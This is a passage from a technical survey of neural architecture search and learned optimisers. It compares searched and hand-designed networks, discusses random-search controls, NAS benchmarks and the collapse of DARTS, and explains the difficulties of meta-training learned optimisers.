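Bello and colleagues' retrained designs, called ResNet-RS, matched the accuracy of the EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One of them matched EfficientNet-B6 and ran faster, even though it did 1.8 times as much arithmetic and had 3.8 times as many parameters. The EfficientNets rely on a kind of convolution that does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, and the larger ones process very large images. Large chips running such networks spend much of their time waiting for data. Tan and Le had set the search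 to keep arithmetic low, but that did not make the networks fast on these chips.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues designed ConvNeXt by hand from the same kind of parts as the searched networks. They began with ResNet-50, raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% by retraining it, and then tried changes one at a time, many of them borrowed from Transformers. The resulting network reached about 82% with 4.5 billion multiply-adds. EfficientNet-B4 is nearly a percentage point more accurate with slightly less arithmetic, but on a graphics processor it classified only 349 images a second, compared with 775 for the small ConvNeXt. A larger ConvNeXt matched EfficientNet-B7's accuracy of 84.3% and was 2.7 times as fast.

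The searched networks kept a modest lead when compared by number of arithmetic operations, but lost it when compared by running time on large chips. None of these studies overturned the result on phones, where the MobileNetV3 search had measured running time on the device.

Researchers also developed these search spaces using photographs. Jeong and colleagues collect published results for ten tasks with more varied data, including heart recordings, fluid flow and satellite data. Networks that experts had designed for each task beat GAEA DARTS, a later version of DARTS, on seven of the ten. This comparison favours the experts, who knew the task in advance. Designs by language-model agents did better than both on most of the tasks.

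### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each token separately. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an attempt to improve on it by evolutionary search. The search included the Transformer in its starting population and scored candidates on English–German translation. The winner had convolutions in its lower layers, some layers split into parallel branches, and a gate that lets one signal scale another.

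The Evolved Transformer matched the large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6% fewer parameters. Its widest lead at any size was at 7 million parameters, where it gained 0.7 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The full design never became standard. Gated feed-forward layers did, but people developed the usual version independently of the search.

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave the search smaller parts. Candidates were programs made of basic operations such as additions, multiplications and convolutions, and the scoring task was predicting the next token. Two changes accounted for most of the gain:

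- The usual activation function in the feed-forward layers, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer squares the result.
- An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, the query, key and value. Primer mixes each of them with the corresponding vectors of the two preceding tokens.

Primer reportedly matched the quality of the T5 Transformer with a quarter of the training compute at 500 million parameters, and matched a Transformer's performance on tasks given with one example with a third of the compute at 1.9 billion.

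Developers have since adopted parts of this design. NVIDIA used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models of 2024 and Nemotron-H models of 2025. Short convolutions on queries, keys and values are now common in substitutes for attention that need less compute, though that line of work also draws on earlier designs by people. Most other developers stayed with a different activation, SwiGLU. They would probably have switched if they had found a fourfold saving in their own models.

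SwiGLU, one of the most widely used parts in language models, is built on an activation function called Swish. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found Swish through an automated search, described in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), but other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand under another name. Noam Shazeer combined it with a gate in 2020 to make SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama models use. The search therefore helped to popularise SwiGLU but did not invent it.

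### Searching inside a trained model

Training thousands of large language models to compare their designs is infeasible, so much recent work starts with a trained model, reuses its weights and searches for replacement layers that need less compute.

NVIDIA's Puzzle method treats each layer as a slot with a list of possible replacements. Bercovich and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 layers. Each layer could have one of six forms of attention and one of nine feed-forward blocks, including the option of leaving either out, which makes 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ models. The program handles this number in three stages:

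1. It trains each replacement on its own to reproduce the output of the original block.
2. It puts one replacement at a time into the full model, records how much the model's predictions suffer, and measures the replacement's speed and memory use.
3. It adds up these scores and solves for the best choice of one option per layer within the speed and memory limits.

Adding up the scores makes it possible to estimate the performance of any of $10^{138}$ models from a few thousand measurements. Further training then helps the chosen layers work together. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 graphics processor, produces up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second as its parent, and keeps 98.4% of the parent's benchmark accuracy.

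The sum is only an approximation, because shrinking one layer changes the input to later layers and so how much they matter. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, therefore shrank the model in three rounds, retraining briefly and measuring again after each, and found that this gave a more accurate model than one large cut. The parent model, Nemotron-3-Super, has mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small feed-forward networks ("experts") and send each token to a few of them. The parent uses 22 experts per token in each of these layers. The smaller model uses between 4 and 18, depending on the layer, and many of its experts are narrower.

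The model shrank from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters. A server running it handles about twice as much traffic as before when each user must receive at least 100 tokens a second, and one H100 can hold eight conversations of a million tokens each, up from one. The cuts reduced performance most on software engineering, so Bercovich and colleagues gave the model extra reinforcement learning in that area.

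### Jet-Nemotron and the placement of attention

In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the kind of layer as well as its size. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has full attention in all 28 layers. They gave every layer a second path with linear attention (a running summary of the text), trained random mixtures of the two, as in a supernet, and searched for the layers where full attention mattered most. The final 2-billion-parameter model keeps full attention in layers 15 and 20. Layers 21 and 22 use attention over a short window, and the other 24 use JetBlock, a new linear-attention block the researchers designed themselves.

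Because they added these pieces one at a time, readers can see what each contributed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| After this step | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hybrid | 52.8 | 26.5 | 62.6 |
| Searched placement of full attention | 55.8 | 31.2 | 66.6 |
| Best existing linear block | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 |
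| JetBlock, designed by people | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 |
| Searched sizes within the block | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 |

Searched placement and sizes account for 6.8 of the 8.4 points gained in mathematics, and the newly invented block accounts for half a point. The sizes came from a simple grid search over nine combinations, in which the best combination had about 12% more parameters than the original block but ran at the same speed.

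On an H100 with 64,000 tokens of context, Jet-Nemotron-2B generates 2,885 tokens a second, 47 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 12 times as many as its own parent. It also scores slightly higher than Qwen3 on a harder version of MMLU (39.0 against 37.8). The speed ratios almost exactly match the ratios of the memory that the models need for past tokens: 154 megabytes for Jet-Nemotron, 1,792 for its parent and 7,168 for Qwen3. Almost any layout with only two full-attention layers would have brought most of that speed, but the search found one that stayed accurate. The speed advantage over Qwen3 is smaller on shorter texts, falling to about 16 times at 4,000 tokens.

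In a fairer test, Gu and colleagues gave the parent model the same additional training data. Jet-Nemotron still scored higher, with 59.6 against 56.7 on MMLU and 40.2 against 37.6 in mathematics. However, it has about a third more parameters than its parent, so the layout may not explain all of the difference.

Placement matters more when less attention remains. Chen and colleagues compared their DASH layouts with published results for other ways of converting the same 36-layer model, using a test of retrieval from texts of about 4,000 tokens. With attention equivalent to roughly five full layers, even spacing scored 44.1 and DASH 73.6. With the equivalent of 18 layers, even spacing scored 80.3 and DASH 91.4. The best earlier method for ranking layers came much closer to DASH, scoring 70.8 with the smaller amount of attention and 90.6, less than a point behind, with the larger.

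### New arrangements trained from scratch

Architectures found by searching inside a trained model inherit what that model learned. *Composer*, from Meta and the University of Texas at Austin, tests the bolder idea that a search can find a better arrangement of layers for a model trained from scratch. The first version (2025) covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a later version (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 8 billion. The search arranges only attention and feed-forward layers, in tiny models trained on artificial puzzles, then repeats or stretches the best patterns to full size.

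A standard Transformer has equal numbers of attention and feed-forward layers. Composer selected architectures with twice as many feed-forward layers as attention layers, arranged in blocks such as two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers. Acun and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with this pattern and with the Llama 3.2 architecture on the same 37.5 billion tokens. The searched architecture had a loss of 2.77, against 2.80 for Llama 3.2, and an average accuracy of 60.8% on six benchmarks, against 58.7%. The searched models also trained about 1.25 times as fast because they had fewer layers and less attention.

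The Sandwich Transformer, a human design from 2020, was a stronger rival to Composer than Llama 3.2. It puts extra attention layers at the start and extra feed-forward layers at the end. In the same test its loss was also 2.77. Its average accuracy was 59.9%, about a point below Composer's, but almost three quarters of that gap came from a single benchmark of science questions. On the other five benchmarks, the gap averaged 0.3 points. Composer's design still costs less to run because it has a smaller share of attention layers than the Sandwich Transformer, which keeps the usual equal split between attention and feed-forward layers.

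Other papers report gains of similar size. The *Nemotron-Flash* search found a hybrid of about 500 million parameters that beat every baseline of that size by more than 1.2 points on commonsense questions. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to arrange the layers, and their designs outperformed Composer's. All of these designs combine layer types that people had already invented, and the comparisons cover only models far smaller than the leading ones.

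### Searched parts in the models of 2026

The clearest cases of searched design in this year's releases are NVIDIA's compressed models. Besides the Puzzle model, NVIDIA built *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) for personal machines with a fixed amount of memory. NVIDIA calculated a target number of parameters from the 24-gigabyte limit. A program resembling DARTS then chose the number and width of the experts in each layer, with a penalty for missing the target. Each layer kept between 240 and 496 of its original 512 experts.

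The cut lowered the average score on nine benchmarks from 57.6 to 54.7, measured before further training and before the developers rounded most of the weights to about two bits each. They report that the finished model beats others of similar memory size on many benchmarks. That success is partly due to the much larger parent model and the rounding, neither of which came from the search.

Few developers outside NVIDIA report anything comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether a search shaped them. Hybrids are common among openly documented models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the layer mix of 59 releases. GLM-5.3-Flash, from August, combines linear attention with sparse attention at a ratio of about three to one; the sparse kind reads only selected earlier tokens.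 MiniCPM-SALA, from February, has a similar pair at the same ratio. An engineer can choose such a ratio without a search, although a search could also produce it. The layouts that programs choose for trained models tend to be irregular, like Jet-Nemotron's two full-attention layers at positions 15 and 20.

Even NVIDIA's two 2026 searches worked within a fixed plan. Their parent models have 88 layers: 40 with experts, 40 of a linear type called Mamba, and 8 with attention. Both compressed models kept all 88 layers.

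## How much of the gain came from the search itself?

A searched network's accuracy can come from the search strategy, the search space people designed, or the recipe used to train the final network. Papers on architecture search often changed all three at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older human-designed network scores 94% and a new paper's searched network scores 97.2%. Trained with the paper's recipe, the older network reaches 96%. Networks drawn at random from the paper's search space and trained the same way average 96.9%. The recipe then accounts for 2 percentage points of the gain, the space for 0.9 and the search for 0.3.

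To measure how much the search contributed, researchers need a control that picks architectures at random and keeps everything else the same. Random sampling trains a few random architectures and averages their scores, which shows how good the search space is. Random search tries many architectures and keeps the best, so it is harder to beat, especially if it gets the same computing budget as the method being tested. Early comparisons did not give it that budget. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random architectures on text and the best of 24 on images.

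### Random search with a full budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, in the same search space. Their first version of random search stops training weak candidates early. It trains random architectures for one epoch, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. It evaluated more than 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and more than 700 in 9 GPU-days on CIFAR-10.

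The second version keeps the shared weights of ENAS but has no controller. It trains the weights on random candidates, uses them to score a few thousand more, and trains the best one from scratch.

| Search in the DARTS space | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, small budget (Liu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
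| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 56 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 56 equally likely words, so lower is better in both columns.

On CIFAR-10, DARTS beat the small-budget random-search baseline by about half a point and random search with early stopping by a quarter of a point. On text, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS, but a second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5, so the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted the settings of the weight-sharing version step by step until it matched or beat DARTS. The early-stopping version is the cleaner control because it ran on nearly default settings, and DARTS beat it on both tasks by a modest margin.

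Human designs were competitive on the text task too. An LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, reached 56.3 after researchers tuned its training settings, and a variant with a more elaborate output layer reached 54.4.

### Against the average architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method they drew eight random architectures from its own space, ran the search eight times, and trained all sixteen networks with the method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement:

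$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_m - \mathrm{Acc}_r}{\mathrm{Acc}_r}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $\mathrm{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the search did worse than the average random architecture. Only one method, P-DARTS, improved on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where researchers had tuned these methods, the best gain was 0.69 percentage points.

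The training recipe had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them with ten different recipes. The fullest recipe blanks out part of each training image, distorts the images in other ways, trains for 1,500 epochs instead of 600 and widens the networks. It beat the plainest recipe by more than 3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though some of that gain came from the networks' larger size. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record for networks found by search.

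Searching could gain little because most architectures in the search space were about equally accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures with one standard recipe, accuracy averaged 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst scored 96.18%. Retraining an architecture from a different random seed moved its score by 0.13 points on average, more than half of that standard deviation. They then replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the quality must therefore come from what people had fixed beforehand, such as the way the cells are built and stacked.

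Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran a similar test with ten random seeds per method. On Penn Treebank, single randomly picked architectures had an average perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, which uses a learned predictor. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat the random picks by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the searches are no better than random selection. That seems too strong for the image results, where the gains were very small but real. In their own statistical tests, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was about 1% for ENAS and lower for NAO.

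### Looking up the answer

Controls like these take a lot of compute, because every repeat of a search means training many networks. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained all 423,000 distinct cells of a small search space on CIFAR-10, three times at each of four training lengths, and published the results as a table. The training took more than 100 TPU-years. Researchers can now test a search strategy by looking up each score in milliseconds. Ying and colleagues used the table to run each of several strategies 500 times, which would otherwise have taken over 900 TPU-years.

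With that many repeats, the better strategies clearly beat random search. Regularised evolution and two others overtook it after about 25 architectures, reached its final accuracy about five times faster, and continued to improve. This is probably because cells in the table that differ by only a few edits tend to score alike, so a small change to a good cell is more likely to produce another good one than a fresh random draw. A random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of the dozen best cells.

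A fivefold saving in search time can still mean a tiny gain in accuracy. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table that covers three datasets and also suits methods that share weights. Each cell has four nodes joined by six connections, with five possible operations for each connection, which gives the $5^6 = 15{,}625$ descriptions. All the searches below used CIFAR-10, and the other columns show how the chosen cells did when trained on two harder datasets. (ImageNet-16-120 consists of 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.)

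| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |
| ResNet cell, designed by people | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Regularised evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 87.66% | 58.33% | 31.14% |
| DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |

Evolution beat random search by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by about a point on the harder datasets. The ResNet cell, which required no search, did as well as evolution on CIFAR-10. The weight-sharing methods did far worse than plain random search.

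### How shared weights scramble the ranking

A search with shared weights can only be as good as the ranking those weights produce. Yu and colleagues tested this ranking on a space of just 32 recurrent networks. They trained each network separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the resulting order with the order under shared weights. The Kendall correlation averaged −0.004, so on average, the shared weights gave no indication of which networks were better. The correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on the random seed.

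For the image cells of NAS-Bench-101, the correlation fell steadily from 0.44 with three nodes per cell to 0.20 with seven. A correlation of 0.20 means ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found that the rankings had some relation to the true order but were far from matching it, and that they varied widely between runs.

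Other researchers had reported a strong correlation in 2018, but they trained the shared weights differently, by randomly dropping paths through the network, and checked only a small sample of architectures. How badly shared weights distort the ranking of architectures may therefore depend on how the weights are trained.

Yu and colleagues then replaced the shared-weight scores in ENAS and NAO with the true scores from the table. The chance that the best of ten runs would beat the best of ten random picks rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. This is good evidence that the search strategies themselves worked, and that the shared-weight scores had made their results worse.

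### Why DARTS can collapse

DARTS failed on NAS-Bench-201 by choosing a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, for all six connections in the cell. Each node adds up what it receives, so this cell only multiplies its input by four. All the learning happens in the few fixed layers that Dong and Yang placed around the cells.

The likely cause is that a skip connection has no weights to train, so it is useful from the first step of the search, whereas a convolution starts with random weights and distorts its input until training improves them. Early gradient updates therefore raise the skip connection's score. This shrinks the convolution's share of the mixture, so the convolution receives smaller gradients and learns more slowly, which widens the gap.

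Skips also help the large mixed network to train, because they carry the signal past layers that have not learned anything yet. DARTS gives skips higher scores for this help. But when the search ends, the program keeps only the top-scoring operation on each connection and discards the convolutions that the skips were helping to train.

Dong and Yang suggest that this may be because Liu and colleagues chose the settings of DARTS for a different search space. They also observed that the cells got worse as the search went on, so stopping early would have helped.

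One remedy is to limit the skips. P-DARTS allows at most two in a cell and randomly disables some of them during the search. This works, but the limit is a human rule about what a good cell looks like. Dong and Yang ask researchers not to use such rules on their benchmark, since anyone can look up the best cell and write a rule that favours it.

Later versions of DARTS have largely fixed the collapse on this benchmark. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them, DrNAS, β-DARTS and Λ-DARTS, at 94.36% on CIFAR-10, where the best possible score is 94.37%. The three have identical scores on every dataset, so they presumably all found the same cell. The collapse was therefore a fault of the original method, not of gradient-based search in general. It is less certain that the later versions would do as well in a search space where the best architecture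 is unknown, because researchers have been able to look up this benchmark's results since 2020.

### Improving the space by hand

If nearly every architecture in a good space does well, researchers may gain more by improving the space than by searching it harder. Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook improved the space with RegNet in 2020. They started from about $10^{18}$ networks similar to ResNet, each with four stages whose depth, width and inner proportions could vary freely. They trained 500 of these networks, chosen at random, for a few epochs and looked at the distribution of errors instead of the best network.

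Then they tried a restriction, such as making later stages wider than earlier ones, and drew a new sample. If the distribution improved or stayed the same, they kept the restriction. After several rounds they had a simple rule, that width grows roughly linearly with depth, and about $3 \times 10^8$ networks remained. A short random search was enough to find good ones. These outperformed EfficientNets under comparable training and ran up to five times as fast on graphics processors. People chose every restriction, so they deserve most of the credit for RegNet.

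### Unfamiliar tasks and larger spaces

A search should contribute more on a task that nobody designed the search space for. The ten varied tasks on which expert designs mostly beat GAEA DARTS come from the NAS-Bench-360 benchmark. The results that Jeong and colleagues compile also include a standard Wide ResNet, used without modification, which GAEA DARTS beat on seven of the ten tasks. On images projected onto a sphere, GAEA DARTS had an error of 48%, compared with 86% for the Wide ResNet and 67% for the experts' network. But on signals from arm muscles, its error was 18%, compared with 7% for the Wide ResNet.

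Unseen NAS hides the tasks from the competitors. Across seven of its datasets, ResNet-18 had an average error of 26%, against 15% for conventional architecture search. The 15% is based on the best of six methods for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, so it overstates how well the search would do if someone had to pick a method in advance. Two of the six methods were also random searches. The gap shows that trying many architectures helps on an unfamiliar task, but it is weak evidence for any particular search strategy.

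Defenders of architecture search can fairly answer that the early controls were run in search spaces where even bad choices scored well. Yang and colleagues themselves called for more expressive spaces that contain both good and bad networks. Some support for this argument comes from outside image classification. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. Twenty architectures from a trained controller reliably scored higher than twenty random ones, though training the controller had already taken a good deal of computing.

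The 2024 einspace search space is a stronger test because it combines basic operations into networks using a grammar, and most random combinations perform poorly. The table gives error rates on three Unseen NAS tasks: identifying a language from encoded words, classifying tiles made of four small photographs, and predicting the result of a chess game from the board.

| Error | Language | Tiled photographs | Chess |
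|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 1,000 networks | 13.0% | 69.1% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-18, no search | 7.8% | 52.9% | 40.7% |
| Evolution from ResNet-18, 500 networks | 3.2% | 39.4% | 39.7% |

On the first two tasks, evolution did far better than random search while using half as many networks. But it started from ResNet-18, which was already better than anything random search found, and that accounts for slightly more than half of evolution's lead. The rest, about 5 points on language and 14 on the photographs, is much more than any search gained in the DARTS space. On chess, evolution improved on ResNet-18 by only a point, and random search did slightly better.

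The advantage disappears again in narrower spaces. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to design small search spaces for six tasks, and regularised evolution and random search each won on three. Random search with only 160 networks had an error of 11% on the tiled photographs in these spaces, compared with 69% in einspace.

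## How is an optimiser learned?

Architecture search mostly tries separate designs and compares their scores. Learning an optimiser can be more direct because the update rule is itself a small neural network. Its parameters can change by tiny amounts, so the outer loop can look for the direction in which a small change would improve training. Finding that direction is much harder than writing the network, which is fairly easy.

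### A recurrent network as the update rule

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written formula with a recurrent network $m$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t, \qquad (u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(g_t,\, h_t;\,\omega)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $u_t$ is the change to the parameters, $h_t$ is the optimiser's memory of earlier steps, and $\omega$ is the optimiser's own parameters. AdamW fits the same template, with the two running averages as its memory and a fixed formula as $m$.

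A single network that took in every gradient at once would be far too large. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore applied a small network to each parameter separately, an LSTM with two layers of 20 units and about 5,000 parameters of its own. It takes in the parameter's gradient and outputs the change to that parameter. All the copies share $\omega$, but each keeps its own memory, so two parameters with different histories get different updates. This memory holds 80 numbers for every parameter of the network being trained, compared with two for AdamW.

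"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" (2016) describes an optimiser meta-trained on 100-step runs of a digit classifier with one layer of 20 units. It beat Adam and three other standard optimisers, all with tuned learning rates, on those runs, on runs of 200 steps, and on classifiers with 40 units or two layers. But it worked poorly when the classifier's activation function was ReLU instead of the sigmoid. This was an early failure of meta-generalisation, the ability of a learned optimiser to work on tasks, model sizes and run lengths outside its meta-training.

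### A tiny network with better inputs

Later designs dropped the recurrent network. The optimiser in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* is an ordinary feed-forward network with about 1,000 parameters. It has no memory of its own, so ordinary code computes running averages of the gradient and passes them in. A version from 2022, which most recent work builds on, has fewer than 200 parameters. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, list its 39 inputs for each parameter:

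- the parameter's value and its gradient;
- three running averages of the gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, one running average of the squared gradient, and four numbers computed from these;
- 18 numbers based on the average squared gradient in the parameter's row and column of its weight matrix;
- 11 numbers that track training progress.

Each progress number is $\tanh(t/c)$, where $t$ is the current step and $c$ ranges from 1 to 100,000. At step 100, the number is already at its maximum of 1 for $c = 1$, but is 0.76 for $c = 100$ and 0.01 for $c = 10{,}000$. Together, the numbers show how many steps have passed, so the network can make its updates smaller late in a run.

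The network has two outputs for each parameter, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which give the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

Both constants, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are usually 0.001, so that an untrained optimiser starts with small steps.

People supply much more of this design than they did in 2016. Three of the inputs are nearly AdamW's step, so a network that output one of them unchanged would behave much like Adam. The network therefore starts with the main ideas of existing optimisers and learns how to combine them during meta-training.

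VeLO, the largest learned optimiser so far, adds an LSTM that produces a learning rate and the small network's parameters for each weight matrix. Celo2 learns less. It has no progress inputs or magnitude output. Instead, the program makes each matrix update roughly orthogonal, as Muon does, and rescales it to a standard size, and the user sets the learning rate and its schedule. In a test of a simpler version of Celo2 on a small language model, restoring the magnitude output raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.90. People still seem able to set the step size, which earlier designs tried to learn, better than a learned optimiser can.

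### The meta-objective

Meta-training needs a score for the whole training run, called the meta-objective. The run of inner steps that it covers is an unroll. For an unroll of $T$ steps, the two usual choices are the average loss and the final loss:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t)\right] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{final}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_T)\big]$$

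The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over training tasks, starting parameters and batches of data.

Users mostly care about the final loss, and VeLO's developers trained it to minimise that. Most others use the average or sum of the losses across the training run, because it gives the outer loop information about every step. The average also rewards optimisers that make fast early progress, even if they end up slightly worse. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) found this on linear regression in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their learned optimiser had a better average loss than gradient descent with momentum, but the latter was still improving late in the run.

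### A worked case

The obvious way to improve $\omega$ is to compute the gradient of $J$ by applying the chain rule backwards through every training step. A very simple optimiser shows what goes wrong. Let the loss be $L(x) = x^2/2$, let $x$ start at 1, and let the optimiser be plain gradient descent with one learnable number, the step size $a$. The gradient of this loss is $x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1-a$. After 100 steps,

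$$L(x_{100}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^{200}, \qquad \frac{dL(x_{100})}{da} = -100\,(1-a)^{199}$$

The best step size is 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. Any step size between 0 and 2 eventually converges to the minimum, and above 2 each step overshoots by more than the last.

| Step size $a$ | Final loss | Gradient of the final loss | Gradient of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 \times 10^{-61}$ | $-1.2 \times 10^{-58}$ | $-0.009$ |
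| 1.9 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $0.25$ |
| 2.1 | $9 \times 10^{7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $9 \times 10^{8}$ |

At 0.5, the gradient of the final loss is so small that adding it to $a$ would change nothing at a computer's normal precision. At 2.1, one outer step with a learning rate of 0.01 would move $a$ by 170 million. No single outer learning rate works for both. Averaging the loss over the run fixes the vanishing gradient but hardly helps with the exploding one.

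For a real network, the step size multiplies a matrix of curvatures, the Hessian $H$, and the same calculation gives

$$\frac{dL(\theta_T)}{da} = -\, g_T \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left[\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\big(I - aH_j\big)\right] g_i$$

The product in brackets carries the effect of a change at step $i$ through all the later steps. If the factors usually stretch some direction by more than 1, the product can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In the worked example, every factor is $1-a$.

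### Chaotic training runs

The exploding gradient in the worked case has the right sign, so a program could cap its size and still lower $a$. Neural networks are harder because their training can be chaotic, which means tiny changes at the start lead to very different results.

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* gives an example using the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has two valleys, one at $w = 0$ and a deeper one near 3.6. The optimiser starts at $w=-1.2$ and has one learnable number, its momentum. With low momentum, $w$ settles in the first valley, and with somewhat more it rolls over into the second. With more still, it swings between the two before settling in one of them. In a long run, a slight change in momentum can therefore make the final loss jump from one value to another, and near each jump the gradient of the final loss with respect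 to momentum is enormous. The paper also describes training one small network with 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with all randomness fixed. Within 40 steps, the runs had produced drastically different networks.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a learned optimiser in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021). They changed its parameters along a line and plotted the average loss of the network it trained. The curve was smooth with short unrolls, but parts of it became jagged with longer ones. In the jagged parts, the variance of the meta-gradient (the gradient with respect to $\omega$) grew exponentially with the length of the unroll. They chose this line as the clearest case out of ten, and many other lines stayed smooth. But they also point out that optimisation tends to move towards unstable regions. Meta-training could stay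 in the stable regions by taking extremely small steps, but the resulting optimiser would be slow.

### Short unrolls and small steps

Shorter unrolls limit the explosion because fewer factors multiply together. In the worked case at $a = 2.1$, the gradient after 20 steps is about 800 instead of 17 billion. Shorter unrolls also save memory, since the chain rule needs the intermediate results of the whole unroll. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a method called truncation, in which they cut their 100-step runs into pieces of 20 steps and updated $\omega$ after each piece. An optimiser meta-trained this way usually does poorly on much longer runs, according to the survey *Learning to Optimize* (2021).

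One reason is that a short unroll rewards the wrong behaviour. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) traced this to noisy gradients combined with uneven curvature. The worked case has neither, and its best step size is 1 whether the run lasts one step or 100.

Adding a second parameter is enough to show the bias. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(x^2 + 0.01\,y^2)$, training starts at $x=0$ and $y=20$, and the gradient for $x$ has added noise with variance 1. The expected loss starts at 2.00.

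| Step size | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.77 |

With the large step size, noise makes $x$ fluctuate more, which immediately adds 0.5 to the loss. The large step size also moves $y$ ten times as fast along its shallow slope, but this takes many steps to make up for the added loss. The small step size therefore has the lower loss after 10 steps but a much higher one after 100. Ten more steps at a step size of 0.1 would then reduce the fluctuations in $x$ and cut the large-step run's loss from 0.77 to about 0.35. Engineers lower the learning rate near the end of a run for much the same reason.

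Wu and colleagues found the same bias in real networks. Even when they scored learning rates over 100 steps, the outer loop chose values that were too small by several orders of magnitude. *Understanding and correcting pathologies* describes another experiment, in which the outer loop started from a nearly ideal learning rate for Adam. With short truncations, it lowered the learning rate and made the full run worse. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

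Long unrolls therefore give gradients that are too noisy to use, and short ones give gradients that are biased.

### Evolution strategies

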